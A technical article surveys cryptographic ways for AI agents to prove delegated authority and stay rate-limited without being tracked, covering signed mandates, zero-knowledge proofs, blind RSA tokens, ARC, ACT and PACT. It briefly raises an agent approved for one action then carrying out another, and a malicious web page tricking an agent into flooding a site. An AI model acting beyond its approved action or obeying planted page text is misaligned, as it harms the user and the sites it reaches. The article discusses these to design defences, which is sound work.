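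Nelson's protocol makes it easier for Ana to withdraw authority. She can publish a signed revocation to the log and choose whether it also cancels the permissions of agents further down the chain. For live systems, Nelson recommends checking the log every 60 seconds, though a revoked agent could still make a quick payment between checks. Human Delegation Provenance is meant to work offline, so it has no list of revoked tokens, and Ana has to wait for hers to expire. Dalugoda recommends that tokens for sensitive uses last only minutes.

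### Proving a mandate without showing it

With either of these designs, the landlord's software can read Ana's mandate. A landlord who learns that she is willing to pay £300 has little reason to accept £250. Ana would do better to prove that £250 is within her limit without revealing the limit.

A zero-knowledge proof could do this. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, set out what such a proof should establish. The agent gives the verifier a public statement

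$$x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)$$

where $id$ identifies the agent, $h_q$ is a hash of its request and $h_c$ is a hash of the context, such as the session or the level of risk. The remaining items are a policy identifier $pid$, a number $n$ for one-time use and a time $t$. The agent keeps its secret key and any private attributes to itself. Its proof shows that the secret key matches $id$, that the request and the context match their hashes, and that the attributes, request and context together satisfy the policy.

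The design aims at several properties:

- **Principal binding:** another agent cannot present the proof as its own.
- **Request binding:** a proof for a £250 deposit cannot authorise a £1,500 transfer.
- **Policy binding:** a proof made under one version of the rules does not count under another.
- **Replay resistance:** nobody can use the same proof twice. The verifier has to remember each $n$ it has accepted and reject old requests, so this property depends on good record-keeping as well as on cryptography.

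The four conditions are not enough for Ana, because they do not require anyone to have signed the private attributes. An agent could claim a limit of £5,000 that Ana never set and truthfully prove that £1,500 is below it. To prevent this, the policy would have to include a check that Ana signed the limit. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat delegation separately, so their proof would have to work alongside a signed mandate.

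They also built a prototype. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, it took an average of 352 milliseconds to create a proof and 309 to check one, including program startup. Each proof was 805 bytes. Those times would be acceptable for a deposit but might add up if an agent needed a new proof for every click.

The prototype links a proof to one agent and to the hash of a planned series of actions, and it keeps the agent's attributes private. Its verifier rejects numbers it has seen before. Policy binding is only partial, because the developers built a fixed policy into the program and left the policy identifier out of the public statement. They have not yet implemented the link to context. They also have not tested a chain of agents or had the cryptographic circuit independently audited, and they sketch the security arguments only informally.

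The proof may not even show that the hashed plan is the one that satisfied the policy, because the prototype's software probably calculates the hash outside the proof. The prototype's circuit has only 531 constraints, the equations that a proof covers, while a standard circuit for SHA-256, the hash applied to the plan, needs tens of thousands.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández emphasise that the proof covers only a request, so an agent may get approval for one action and then carry out another. Better code would not remove this limit. It matters less when the party that checks the request also carries it out, since a bank, for example, can execute exactly the payment it has just checked. But if a gateway approves a plan and the agent then carries it out elsewhere, the proof does not show what the agent actually did.

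The proof also leaves the agent's identifier visible, so if that identifier stays the same, even sites that cannot read Ana's mandate can link her errands to each other.

### Standards at the end of 2026

No finished standard seems to cover delegation from a person, through several agents, to an unfamiliar website. The closest is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published in January 2020. It lets software exchange one token for another that names both the user and whoever is acting for them, and it can record a series of actors. Each exchange requires an authorisation server that both sides can reach.

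IETF working groups have adopted several relevant drafts, which means they have agreed to develop them but not necessarily that they approve the contents. The Web Bot Auth group adopted *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* on 1 September, and the draft is on course to become a formal standard if the group can agree on it. The OAuth group has adopted a way to carry identity and authorisation from one organisation's systems to another's, and the IETF (2026) invited final comments on it until 11 May. This would help when Ana's agent and her bank rely on different login systems, though it was not designed only for AI agents.

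*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying existing standards to agents before inventing new protocols. Its authors come from companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. The IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identity for software that runs across several systems, has taken up the draft, and the IETF's record shows that a working-group document has since replaced it.

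Most of the more ambitious ideas about chains come from individuals. Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the OAuth group alone. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would add a verifiable list of handovers to an ordinary OAuth token, and *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) would add a signed receipt for each handover. Kumar's draft, Human Delegation Provenance and Delegation Receipts are also individual proposals. Such drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them, so a company that builds on one may end up maintaining it alone.

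In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, and asked for comments. The concept paper imposes no requirements.

Companies are also releasing their own protocols. Proof, an identity-verification company, launched x401 on 25 June 2026. When an agent requests something that needs proof, the website replies with HTTP's existing "401" code and a list of what the agent must show. The agent presents a credential, and the site checks it before granting the request. Forkast describes a chain that starts with a person whose identity has been verified to a level defined by NIST. That person signs a mandate, the agent presents it, and the merchant verifies it independently.

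Proof's *x401* specification lets a site ask for evidence of personhood, country of residence, membership of an organisation and other facts. How much a merchant learns about Ana would therefore depend largely on how much it asked, and on whether she could refuse and still get the flat. As of its launch, x401 was one company's open specification and had not been adopted as a standard. Proof says it will submit x401 to a working group at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

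## How can an agent show that it is vouched for without leaving a trail?

To take a booking, the clinic only needs assurance that a party it trusts has vouched for the visitor and that the visitor can't make a thousand bookings. A blind signature can provide this without revealing Ana's mandate, which contains traceable identifiers. The signer signs a message without seeing it, so it cannot recognise the message when somebody presents it later.

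### Signing a token without seeing it

Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, uses blind signatures to give people tokens they can spend on websites. The issuer signs the tokens, while an "attester" that knows the user decides how many they may have. Cloudflare proposes that AI platforms act as attesters for their users. Ana's agent would then get and spend a token in five steps:

1. Ana logs in to her AI platform, which confirms to the issuer that she still has some of her allowance, perhaps 100 tokens an hour.
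2. Her software picks a random nullifier $k$, disguises ("blinds") it and sends the result to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the blinded value and sends it back.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature $\sigma$ on $k$.
5. The agent later spends the token $(k, \sigma)$ at the clinic, which accepts each $k$ only once.

The platform has a reason to enforce the limit, because the issuer can stop trusting it if it hands out too many tokens.

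The IETF's *RSA Blind Signatures* (2023) describes the most widely used method of blinding. The issuer publishes a large number $N$ and an exponent $e$, and keeps another exponent $d$ secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by $N$. The issuer chooses the exponents so that raising a number to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$ gives back the original number.

Let $m$ be the number that Ana's software derives from $k$. The software picks a random number $r$ and sends

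$$m' = m \, r^e \bmod N$$

The issuer signs this by raising it to its secret power:

$$s' = (m')^d = m^d \, r^{ed} = m^d \, r \bmod N$$

The software divides by $r$ to get $\sigma = m^d \bmod N$, an ordinary RSA signature on $m$. Anyone can check it by confirming that $\sigma^e = m \bmod N$.

Real keys are 2,048 bits long, but $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$ are small enough to follow by hand. Suppose $m = 4$ and $r = 5$. The software calculates $4 \times 5^3 = 500$, which leaves 5 when divided by 33, and sends the 5. The issuer calculates $5^7 = 78{,}125$, which leaves 14, and sends that back. To divide by 5 in this arithmetic, the software multiplies by 20, because $5 \times 20 = 100$ leaves 1. It gets $14 \times 20 = 280$, which leaves a signature of 16. The clinic calculates $16^3 = 4{,}096$, which leaves 4, and accepts the token because this matches $m$.

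The issuer saw only the numbers 5 and 14. If it later sees the token 4 with the signature 16, it can't tell from the numbers whether the token is Ana's, because the token 7 with the signature 28 fits her request equally well, with $r = 17$. For any request and practically any token, exactly one value of $r$ would connect them, and Ana's software chose $r$ at random. So even if the issuer keeps every request and obtains every token the clinic has accepted, it can't use the numbers to match them, though it might be able to use the timing of the requests.

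This protection holds however much computing power the issuer has. A quantum computer that broke RSA could forge new tokens but could not link old ones to the people who requested them, as Patton (2026) explains in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, a presentation to the IETF's Privacy Pass working group.

A dishonest issuer could try to mark Ana's tokens by signing them with a key it used for nobody else. Her software would notice if it checked each finished signature against the issuer's published key. The documentation for *RSABlindSignatureClient*, part of the Bouncy Castle cryptography library, includes this step. The check helps only if everyone sees the same published key. An issuer with many active keys could still divide its users into small groups, so *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) recommends limiting how many keys an issuer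 uses at once.

Blinding matters most when the issuer already knows a lot about who requests its tokens. Persona, a company that checks people's identities, issues blind RSA tokens through a service called Relay. Persona knows which business customer requests each signature. If it also saw the token, it could connect that customer to a later visit meant to be anonymous.

### What the token hides, and from whom

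Cloudflare says that no party, including the attester, can tell which user received a given token. This is true if the blinding happens on Ana's own device. But many agents run in their platform's data centre, where the platform already sees Ana's errands and could record $k$ next to her account. The issuer still cannot track her, and the clinic and the landlord still cannot link her visits by comparing tokens.

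The clinic learns from a token only that a platform the issuer trusts allowed one of its account holders to have it. It does not learn what Ana authorised, or whether she has three accounts and so three allowances. Blind tokens therefore suit the clinic and the landlord's first enquiry much better than they suit the bank.

### Where single-use tokens fall short

Cloudflare's researchers think that these tokens have three limits that make them a poor fit for AI agents.

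One is the traffic needed to issue them. The client sends 256 bytes and receives 256 bytes for each token, so issuing 1,000 tokens takes about 500 kilobytes. Issuers can make the messages smaller with a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function (VOPRF), in which the issuer applies a secret calculation to an input it can't see and proves that it used its usual key. The total traffic still grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

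Tokens also cannot enforce a separate limit at each site. Suppose the platform wants to let Ana make up to 100 requests to each site. If it gives her 100 tokens, she may use them all at the clinic and have none left for the landlord. If she uses the same token at both, the two sites can compare $k$ and link her visits. If she has to request tokens for each site by name, the issuer may learn where she is going.

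Finally, nobody can cancel tokens that a user already holds. A clinic that detects an attack can refuse the request in front of it, but the attacker's other tokens remain valid until the issuer changes its key. The clinic can't pick out those tokens either. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, a presentation at the IETF, points out that a site cannot tell whether a number of tokens came from one client or from different clients. This also protects Ana, so any method of cutting off an attacker has to work without identifying the attacker's tokens.

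### One credential for many uses

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) address the overhead of issuing tokens and the lack of per-site limits. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential that a client can present up to a fixed number of times. No one can link these presentations to each other or to the issuing of the credential.

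ARC relies on elliptic curves. Software can add points on such a curve or multiply a point by a whole number, but ordinary computers cannot feasibly work backwards from the result to the multiplier. Ana's credential contains a secret number $k$ that the issuer never sees. For each visit, her agent calculates a tag

$$t = (k + n)^{-1} H(ctx)$$

where $ctx$ is a context that can identify the site, $H$ turns that context into a point on the curve, and $n$ is a counter that runs from 0 to $N-1$ (here $N$ is the permitted number of uses). The agent sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a validly issued credential.

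If $N = 3$, the agent can make three different tags for the clinic, with $n$ equal to 0, 1 and 2. For a fourth visit it would have to reuse one of these numbers and so repeat a tag the clinic had already recorded. The landlord's site has a different $ctx$, so the agent gets three fresh tags there, and the two sites cannot tell that all six came from one credential. No visit depends on the one before, so the agent can make all its requests at the same time.

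In the version Cloudflare tested, the proof did not cover the range of $n$, and the agent presumably had to reveal the counter. This would leak a little information, because two visits to the same site with the same counter must come from different credentials.

ARC by itself does not let a site revoke a credential, so an attacker can make $N$ requests to every site that accepts it. Cloudflare suggests pairing ARC with single-use tokens. Ana's agent would have to present a token along with the credential, and would receive a new token after each successful request. A site could withhold the next token, but that would cut the agent off everywhere, so a landlord who objected to its behaviour could stop it from reaching the pharmacy. The agent would also be limited to visiting one site at a time.

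### A balance the site cannot see

Another way to limit an agent is to give it a balance of credits. In the simplest version, a site signs a nullifier together with the number of credits left. Each time the agent spends one, the site issues a new credential with a lower number. But the site can use that number to track someone. It could give Ana a balance of 847, give nobody else anything close, and recognise her when she came back with 846.

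Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) hide the balance. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, build them from commitments, which fix a value without revealing it. To request credits, the agent picks a nullifier $k$ and a random number $r$, and sends the commitment

$$K = kH_2 + rH_3$$

where $H_2$ and $H_3$ are fixed, public points on a curve. The issuer decides how many credits $c$ to grant and signs them together with the hidden nullifier:

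$$A = \frac{1}{x + u}\,(G + cH_1 + ctx\,H_4 + K)$$

Here $x$ is the issuer's secret key, $u$ is a random number that the issuer sends with $A$, and $G$, $H_1$ and $H_4$ are other public points. The context, $ctx$, is now a number that ties the credential to a site or period.

To spend $s$ credits, the agent reveals $k$ and $s$ but keeps $c$ and $A$ hidden. It proves that it has a valid signature covering $k$ and that at least $s$ credits are available. It also sends a commitment to what will be left, along with a new nullifier. The site signs that commitment, and can add back $t$ credits if it wants to return some of what the agent has just spent. The new balance is

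$$c - s + t, \qquad 0 \le t \le s$$

The site can therefore lower the balance or return a deposit, but it can't raise the balance above what it was before the request.

Suppose the clinic's booking system gives Ana's agent three credits after her platform vouches for her, and charges one credit for each request:

1. The agent asks which appointments are free. It reveals its first nullifier, $k_1$, and proves that it can afford one credit. The clinic records $k_1$ and signs a new credential with a hidden balance of two.
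2. The agent asks to hold a slot on Thursday and reveals $k_2$. The clinic signs a credential with a hidden balance of one.
3. The agent confirms the booking and reveals $k_3$. Its balance is now zero, so it cannot produce a valid proof for a fourth request.

The clinic is left with three random numbers and a charge of one credit against each. Nothing in them shows whether they came from one agent or three. (The content of the requests might, of course, since the agent has to say which slot it is confirming and at some point whom the appointment is for.)

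Cloudflare built a demonstration along these lines, in which a pizzeria gives an agent a voucher for three slices. The agent collects and spends the voucher's credits through the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI systems to use outside tools. The demonstration showed that an agent can handle the exchange, but did not test whether attackers could bypass the system.

### Proving that 12 is not negative

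The agent must prove that its remaining balance is not negative, because the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. In ACT, numbers wrap at a prime $q$ slightly larger than $2^{252}$. If an agent with no credits could spend one, its balance would be $-1$, which equals $q - 1$ in this arithmetic, and it would have about $2^{252}$ credits to spend.

A range proof prevents this by showing that the balance fits into a small number of binary digits. Suppose an agent has 15 credits and spends three, which leaves 12, and that the system allows four digits, enough for balances from 0 to 15. In binary, 12 is 1100:

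$$12 = (8 \times 1) + (4 \times 1) + (2 \times 0) + (1 \times 0)$$

The agent makes a separate commitment to each digit, with random numbers $\rho_3$ to $\rho_0$ to hide them. It puts the new nullifier $k^*$ in the last one:

$$B_3 = 1H_1 + \rho_3 H_3, \quad B_2 = 1H_1 + \rho_2 H_3$$
$$B_1 = 0H_1 + \rho_1 H_3, \quad B_0 = 0H_1 + k^*H_2 + \rho_0 H_3$$

For each commitment, the agent proves that the digit inside is either 0 or 1, without revealing which. The site then combines them:

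$$8B_3 + 4B_2 + 2B_1 + B_0 = 12H_1 + k^*H_2 + (8\rho_3 + 4\rho_2 + 2\rho_1 + \rho_0)H_3$$

The site can calculate the left-hand side without knowing any of the digits. It then adds $3H_1$ for the credits the agent is spending. The agent proves that the result contains the same balance as its signed credential, which is 15. If the proof is valid, the site signs the combined commitment, which becomes the new credential worth 12.

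An agent that tried to hide a balance of $-1$ would fail, because four binary digits can add up to at most 15 and $q - 1$ is vastly larger. Larger limits require only modestly larger proofs. Under Schlesinger and Katz's formula, a proof with $L$ digits takes $32 \times (14 + 4L)$ bytes, so ten digits (balances up to 1,023) need 1,728 bytes and twenty digits (balances up to just over a million) need 3,008.

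### Cutting off an agent by not renewing it

An ACT credential can't be reused once an agent spends from it, so the agent has to wait for the site to issue a new one with the remaining balance. If the site's operator suspects an attack, the site can keep the spent credits and refuse to issue a new credential. The agent then loses its remaining balance, but the operator never learns whose agent it was.

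The site has to make this decision while it is handling the request. If the clinic realises an hour later that a booking was part of an attack, it has already issued the new credential and has no way to find it. Cloudflare suggests deducting almost no credits for ordinary requests and many more for suspicious ones, so that an attacker might run out before the site was certain that anything was wrong.

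An agent that has lost its credits could request more, so Cloudflare proposes combining the two schemes. Ana's agent would hold an ARC credential with $N = 1$, which would let it introduce itself once to each site. The clinic would then issue its own ACT balance to the agent. If the clinic later declined to renew that balance, the agent could not start again there, because its ARC credential would produce the same tag that the clinic had already recorded. The agent's access to the landlord's site would be unaffected. This is much better than global revocation, at least for an agent that one site has misjudged.

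Non-renewal also gives sites a lot of power over honest users. Schlesinger and Meunier acknowledge that clients have "no cryptographic recourse" if a site accepts a payment and issues nothing. A dropped connection could have the same effect. Ana would be better off under Schlesinger and Katz's rule, which requires issuers to let clients collect a missed credential, at least for a stated period. Schlesinger and Meunier say only that sites may do so.

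Because an agent must wait for its credential to be renewed, it also cannot use one credential for two requests at once. This makes stolen credentials less useful, because if a thief and Ana's agent both try to use the same one, only the first will succeed. An agent can make parallel requests by holding several credentials, if the issuer allows it.

However, the credits are not tied to Ana. Schlesinger and Katz let an agent spend zero credits to get a fresh credential with the same balance, and suggest this as a safe way to transfer credits to someone else. The new holder's credential cannot be linked to the old one. So when the clinic accepts a credit, it knows it once issued that credit to somebody, but it doesn't know whether the platform ever vouched for the person now using it.

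ACT could also leave a trail if a site misused the context number, which the agent reveals with every payment and which carries over to each new credential. If the clinic gave every visitor a different context number, it could follow each of them from request to request. Schlesinger and Katz say that sites wanting full unlinkability must give all clients in the same service or period the same number. This may be hard for Ana's software to check, because Schlesinger and Meunier recommend deriving part of the number from the date with a function whose output looks random. A number made only for Ana would look no different from one given to everyone, so her software would have to compare it with what other people received.

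### What the schemes cost

Cloudflare measured four schemes in October 2025, with ARC and ACT credentials good for 1,000 uses.

| Scheme | Issuer's time for 1,000 uses | Site's time to check one use | Data the client sends per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA | 2,690 ms | 0.037 ms | 300 bytes |
| VOPRF | 99 ms | 0.057 ms | 96 bytes |
| ARC | 1.35 ms | 0.74 ms | 288 bytes |
| ACT | 0.25 ms | 1.79 ms | 1,867 bytes |

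The blind RSA figure in the first column is the time for one token multiplied by 1,000. The time to check an ACT payment includes making the next credential.

Issuing one ARC credential is about 70 times faster than issuing 1,000 VOPRF tokens, but each use takes longer to check. For 1,000 uses, the issuer and the sites together spend about 156 milliseconds on VOPRF tokens, 741 on ARC and 1,785 on ACT. Cloudflare concludes that issuing and checking tokens currently takes a server less computation than checking an anonymous credential. Its figures support this for VOPRF but not for blind RSA, which takes about 2,727 milliseconds in all. However, a site does the least computation if it only checks blind RSA tokens and someone else signs them.

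ACT does not save bandwidth either. Each round of spending and renewal takes about 2 kilobytes, so 1,000 rounds take about 2 megabytes, while issuing and spending 1,000 blind RSA tokens takes 0.8 megabytes. Spending several credits at once would reduce ACT's total. The reasons to use ACT are therefore its hidden balance and revocation, and Cloudflare says much the same about the newer schemes in general.

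Ana would not notice any of these delays, but the operator of a busy site might, since checking 10,000 ACT payments a second would occupy about 18 processor cores.

### Who can check a credential

Anyone with the issuer's public key can check a blind RSA token. ARC and ACT, in the versions that Cloudflare measured, are only privately verifiable, so a site needs the issuer's secret key to check them. Both use a message authentication code, a tag that is created and checked with the same secret key. This makes the calculations faster, but any site that can check a credential can also create one. If an issuer shared its key with a thousand sites, one dishonest site could produce unlimited credits that the other 999 would accept.

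In practice, the issuer and the site have to belong to the same organisation or use the same service provider. Cloudflare gives the example that a credential it issued would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. A landlord whose site used another provider could not accept it, which affects who can vouch for agents.

BBS signatures offer a way round this. The ACT signature is already a variant of BBS, and the full version adds a pairing, a function $\hat{e}$ that combines points from two curve groups. The issuer publishes $W = xG_2$, where $x$ is its secret key and $G_2$ is a public point in the second group. If $X$ is the sum that the issuer signed, so that $A = X/(x+u)$, anyone can check that

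$$\hat{e}(A,\; W + uG_2) = \hat{e}(X,\; G_2)$$

without knowing $x$. To keep visits unlinkable, the agent would prove in zero knowledge that it has values satisfying this equation, instead of showing $A$ itself.

Schlesinger and Katz include a version of ACT that uses pairings in a working copy of *Anonymous Credit Tokens* dated 16 February 2026. They suggest that outside auditors or relay services could use it to check payments without the issuer's secret key. The curve points in this version take 48 bytes instead of 32.

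Public verification would be more useful for ARC than for ACT. A landlord who could check an ACT payment would still need the issuer to sign the remaining balance, which requires the secret key. The landlord would also have to ask whether the agent had already spent the same nullifier elsewhere. With ARC, each site has its own set of tags and can keep its own list of the ones already used, so a publicly verifiable version could let the landlord accept a credential without contacting the issuer.

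### Why the IETF stopped work on ARC

The Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC on 22 October 2025, on condition that a panel of cryptographers would review it (IETF record of *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, 2025). According to the history of the protocol draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group could not develop "an attractive version of ARC with post-quantum unlinkability". The group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026 to concentrate on alternatives, and the drafts expired on 3 September.

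The problem, Patton explains, is that a quantum computer could work backwards from the tag $t$ and $H(ctx)$ to find $k + n$. Suppose someone did this with one tag from the clinic and one from the landlord, and got two enormous numbers that differed by 1. Since $k$ is random, that would almost never happen by chance, so both tags almost certainly came from the same credential. Sites could store tags today and link them years later. Patton thinks suitable quantum computers could arrive as early as 2029.

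ACT does not have this weakness, because the commitment $K$ hides the nullifier perfectly. A quantum computer could still recover the issuer's secret key and forge credits, but an issuer can move to a new scheme before forgery becomes practical. Nobody can take back tags that sites have already collected, so I think the working group was right to treat the loss of privacy as the more urgent problem.

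Patton presented a possible repair, crediting it to Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù. The agent would commit to a random polynomial $f$ of degree $N$ and use $t = f(H(ctx) + n)$ as its tag. Any $N$ values of such a polynomial reveal nothing about the next one, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not link the tags. But the work grows in proportion to $N$, and the limit of $N$ tags covers all sites together, so Ana's visits to the clinic would leave her fewer tags for the landlord. Patton suggests using the polynomial only to open an ACT balance at each site. As of May 2026, the design had no complete security analysis.

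ACT has less formal backing than ARC had. Both of its drafts are individual proposals with an expiry date of 17 August 2026, and no published revision seems to have replaced them. But Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents. For now, a site that wants a finished standard has to use single-use tokens.

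## Who may vouch, and can access stay open?

Anonymous tokens can hide Ana from the clinic, but the clinic has to trust whoever issues them. If only a few companies can vouch for visitors, they can decide who gets to use the web. They could turn away an unpopular browser or a rival's AI agent without learning a user's name.

### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which a system for controlling access can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but its designers have to "pick two". Accountability here means that people who misbehave lose something, such as their access, even if no one can find them.

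The web is decentralised and anonymous by default. Nobody needs permission to visit a site, but an abuser who is blocked may return a minute later with a new account. "Log in with" buttons, which let people use one company's account on other sites, are decentralised and accountable. However, people have to register for them, and the company that runs the login learns which sites they visit.

Cloudflare thinks a system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs rules and somebody to enforce them. It says no widely deployed system has both properties for the same actor. The closest precedent it offers is the certificates that websites use to prove who they are. Rules for the companies that issue certificates, and public logs of what they have issued, help keep websites accountable, but nothing equivalent exists for visitors.

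Cloudflare supports the trilemma with examples of existing systems rather than a proof, but a simple argument supports part of it. Suppose anyone can create a new identity without effort or resources, and nobody can link it to the old one. A site then can't tell a returning abuser from a newcomer, so the harshest penalty it can impose is to treat the abuser like a newcomer. For a heavier penalty, new identities must require some effort or resource, and somebody has to check that the visitor has used it. The site could require computing power by making every visitor solve a puzzle, and it could check the answer itself. But an attacker with a data centre can solve far more puzzles than Ana's phone can.

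This argument shows that somebody has to check for something scarce, but not that one company has to do it. Hundreds of independent issuers could check different things, and each site could choose which issuers to trust. Cloudflare is trying to build such a system. It calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web but admits that it does not yet fully know how to achieve it. The trilemma is therefore a fair summary of existing systems, but it has not been shown to hold for every possible system.

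A stricter kind of accountability, in which the landlord can sue Ana, conflicts with anonymity almost by definition. Combining the two would require a way to reveal her identity under set rules.

### When the device maker vouches

Phones and laptops are scarce, and their manufacturers can build secret keys and privileged code into the hardware. With device attestation, a manufacturer uses these to prove what software a device is running. A site can then infer that the visitor is using an approved browser on a real device and is probably not a bot.

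Google proposed to bring this to the web with Web Environment Integrity. When a site asked for an attestation, the browser would pass the request to an attester, which would check the device, operating system and browser and sign a token if it approved of them. Mozilla argues that users would have lost control, because the attester would have decided which devices and operating systems were acceptable and each website could then have decided which browsers to accept. A new browser would have struggled to get users while sites rejected it, and sites would have had little reason to approve a browser with no users. Critics called the proposal "DRM for the web", after the software that restricts copying of films and music. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023.

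Apple had a more sympathetic reason for its own version. Its iCloud Private Relay service hides users' IP addresses, but many sites judge visitors by the reputation of their address. Some sites show unfamiliar visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for bots, as the technology blog Educated Guesswork explains. *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021) proposed tokens that would let a service limit access without tracking anyone's identity. The team included engineers from Apple, Google, Cloudflare and Fastly, and Apple deployed the tokens across its products in 2022.

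Private Access Tokens build on Privacy Pass, so sites can't use them to link a person's visits. Mozilla credits them with showing that rate limits work, but objects to what they certify. In the W3C TAG's *Private Proof API* discussion, one participant said that a site learned from Apple's system that a "person has bought an Apple device". The site also learned that Apple controlled the device, since Apple decides what software is acceptable.

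Adding other issuers to Apple's system would not be easy. The system protects privacy only if the party that checks the device and the party that issues the token do not collude, because together they could track users. People can at least judge whether to trust two well-known companies. If any website could take on either role, one company could secretly run both.

Device attestation also suits AI agents poorly. An agent in a data centre has no phone to check, and a thousand genuine phones on a rack would all pass even if nobody was using them.

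### How PACT works

Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, grew out of a proposal by Dennis Jackson of Mozilla. In December 2025, Trouton (2025), at Google, brought it to the Anti-Fraud Community Group of the W3C, the web's main standards body. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants at a London workshop the following May gave top priority to sparing users from repeating the same checks on every site. They counted AI agents in the browser as "user agents", the technical term for browsers and other software that acts for a user, so the goal covered those agents too.

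The workshop also produced the outline of a technical design. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes it in detail. MoLE is the family of protocols, and PACT is the wider project that Cloudflare and the browser makers announced in June.

Like Apple's system, the design depends on something that an attacker can't cheaply multiply, but it doesn't have to be hardware. In Ana's case, where it is a newspaper subscription, the process might work like this:

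1. Ana subscribes to an online newspaper. The newspaper acts as an "Anchor" and gives her browser a few endorsements, which are anonymous tokens showing that it trusts her. It has to ration them, because they are useful to other sites only while they are scarce.
2. Her agent, running in her browser, visits the clinic's site for the first time. The clinic's "Moderator", which sets and enforces its limits, sends a list of the Anchors it trusts. The browser spends one endorsement and receives a credential. The Moderator learns that one of the listed Anchors vouched for the visitor, but not which one.
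3. The agent asks for an appointment, and the Moderator asks a yes-or-no question about the credential, such as whether its hidden balance is at least 10. The browser proves the answer without revealing the balance.
4. The Moderator adjusts the balance without seeing it and returns a new credential. If it suspects abuse, it can return nothing.

If Ana has no suitable endorsement, the clinic can use a CAPTCHA or a login instead. The clinic may act as its own Moderator or share one with other sites. When sites share a Moderator, Ana gets better access to all of them if she behaves well on one, and loses access to all of them if she behaves badly.

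The credential could be an Anonymous Credit Token (ACT). A site can't raise the balance of a basic ACT above its earlier level, so rewarding good behaviour would take an extra step. One option would be for Moderators to issue additional credentials, as Schlesinger and colleagues allow.

Schlesinger and colleagues want Anchors and Moderators to be unable to track Ana even if they work together, a much stronger requirement than Apple's system meets. They also want her privacy to be protected even against a future quantum computer, the requirement that ended the IETF's work on ARC.

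### How much a site learns

In the ideal case, the clinic learns one bit of information from each presentation, a yes or a no. Mozilla says "close to a single bit", because in practice a presentation may reveal slightly more.

A Moderator that could keep asking questions about the same balance could halve the range each time. Ten answers would reveal any balance from 0 to 1,023, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If the balance were unusual, the Moderator could then use it to recognize Ana. Schlesinger and colleagues limit how many times a client may present credentials in one context, such as a single visit, which would make finding the balance much harder.

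Timing can also expose Ana to tracking. If her browser has to get a credential before it can answer, its reply takes longer, so the Moderator can guess that the reply uses the credential it has just issued. The Moderator can also slow the exchange to make the delay more distinctive. A browser can reduce the risk by refusing to present a new credential when the exchange has taken too long.

Another leak arises because a credential works only once. Suppose Ana has two sites open, and both use the same Moderator. If the Moderator challenges both at once and only one can answer, it may conclude that the same person is visiting both. Her IP address can also identify her, however little the credential reveals.

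Each site can use only one Moderator. If a site could ask about dozens, it could recognise Ana by which credentials she held.

### Two ways to admit an agent

An agent can carry its user's credential, or its operator can act as an Anchor and vouch for it.

If Ana's agent carries her credential, the clinic gives the agent as much access as she would get. Schlesinger and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the credential alone whether Ana or her agent is using it. If the agent misbehaves, Ana loses some of that access.

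If a malicious web page tricks her agent into flooding the clinic with requests, she may lose access to every site that shares the clinic's Moderator, even when she browses the web herself. She may not find out why, because the Moderator can't identify or contact her. Giving the agent a separate credential and a small balance would put less of her access at risk.

Having the agent carry her credential would not settle Amazon's complaint against Perplexity either, because this method is designed not to reveal when software is placing an order. A site could still guess from the speed or pattern of the requests.

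If the operator vouches for its agents instead, Ana's access is safe and the agent can run in a data centre without using anything from her browser. Sites can put operators in a separate group of Anchors and treat agents differently from people. Schlesinger and colleagues say this arrangement could also serve crawlers that act for no particular user, so an operator's endorsement shows only that a company was willing to use one of its limited supply of endorsements.

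The choice affects who has a reason to prevent abuse. An operator that vouches for its agents risks having Moderators drop it from their lists, which would hurt all its customers. If the customers' credentials are at stake instead, the operator loses much less when an agent goes wrong, even though it is usually better able to fix the problem.

### Why the issuer has to stay hidden

Suppose a site accepts endorsements from 20 Anchors and can find out which of them have endorsed Ana. For each Anchor there are two possibilities, so the number of combinations is

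$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

That is enough, in principle, to give everyone in a large city a different pattern. In practice, many people would share the same few popular Anchors, so most patterns would be less revealing. But one or two unusual endorsements would be enough to make Ana stand out. Even a single endorsement could be sensitive. One from a patients' forum, for example, would suggest that she had an account there.

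MoLE's answer is issuer blinding. Ana's browser holds an endorsement $e$ and knows the public keys $pk_1$ to $pk_{20}$ of the Anchors on the list. It proves in zero knowledge that

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_i, e) = 1 \quad \text{for some } i \text{ from 1 to 20}$$

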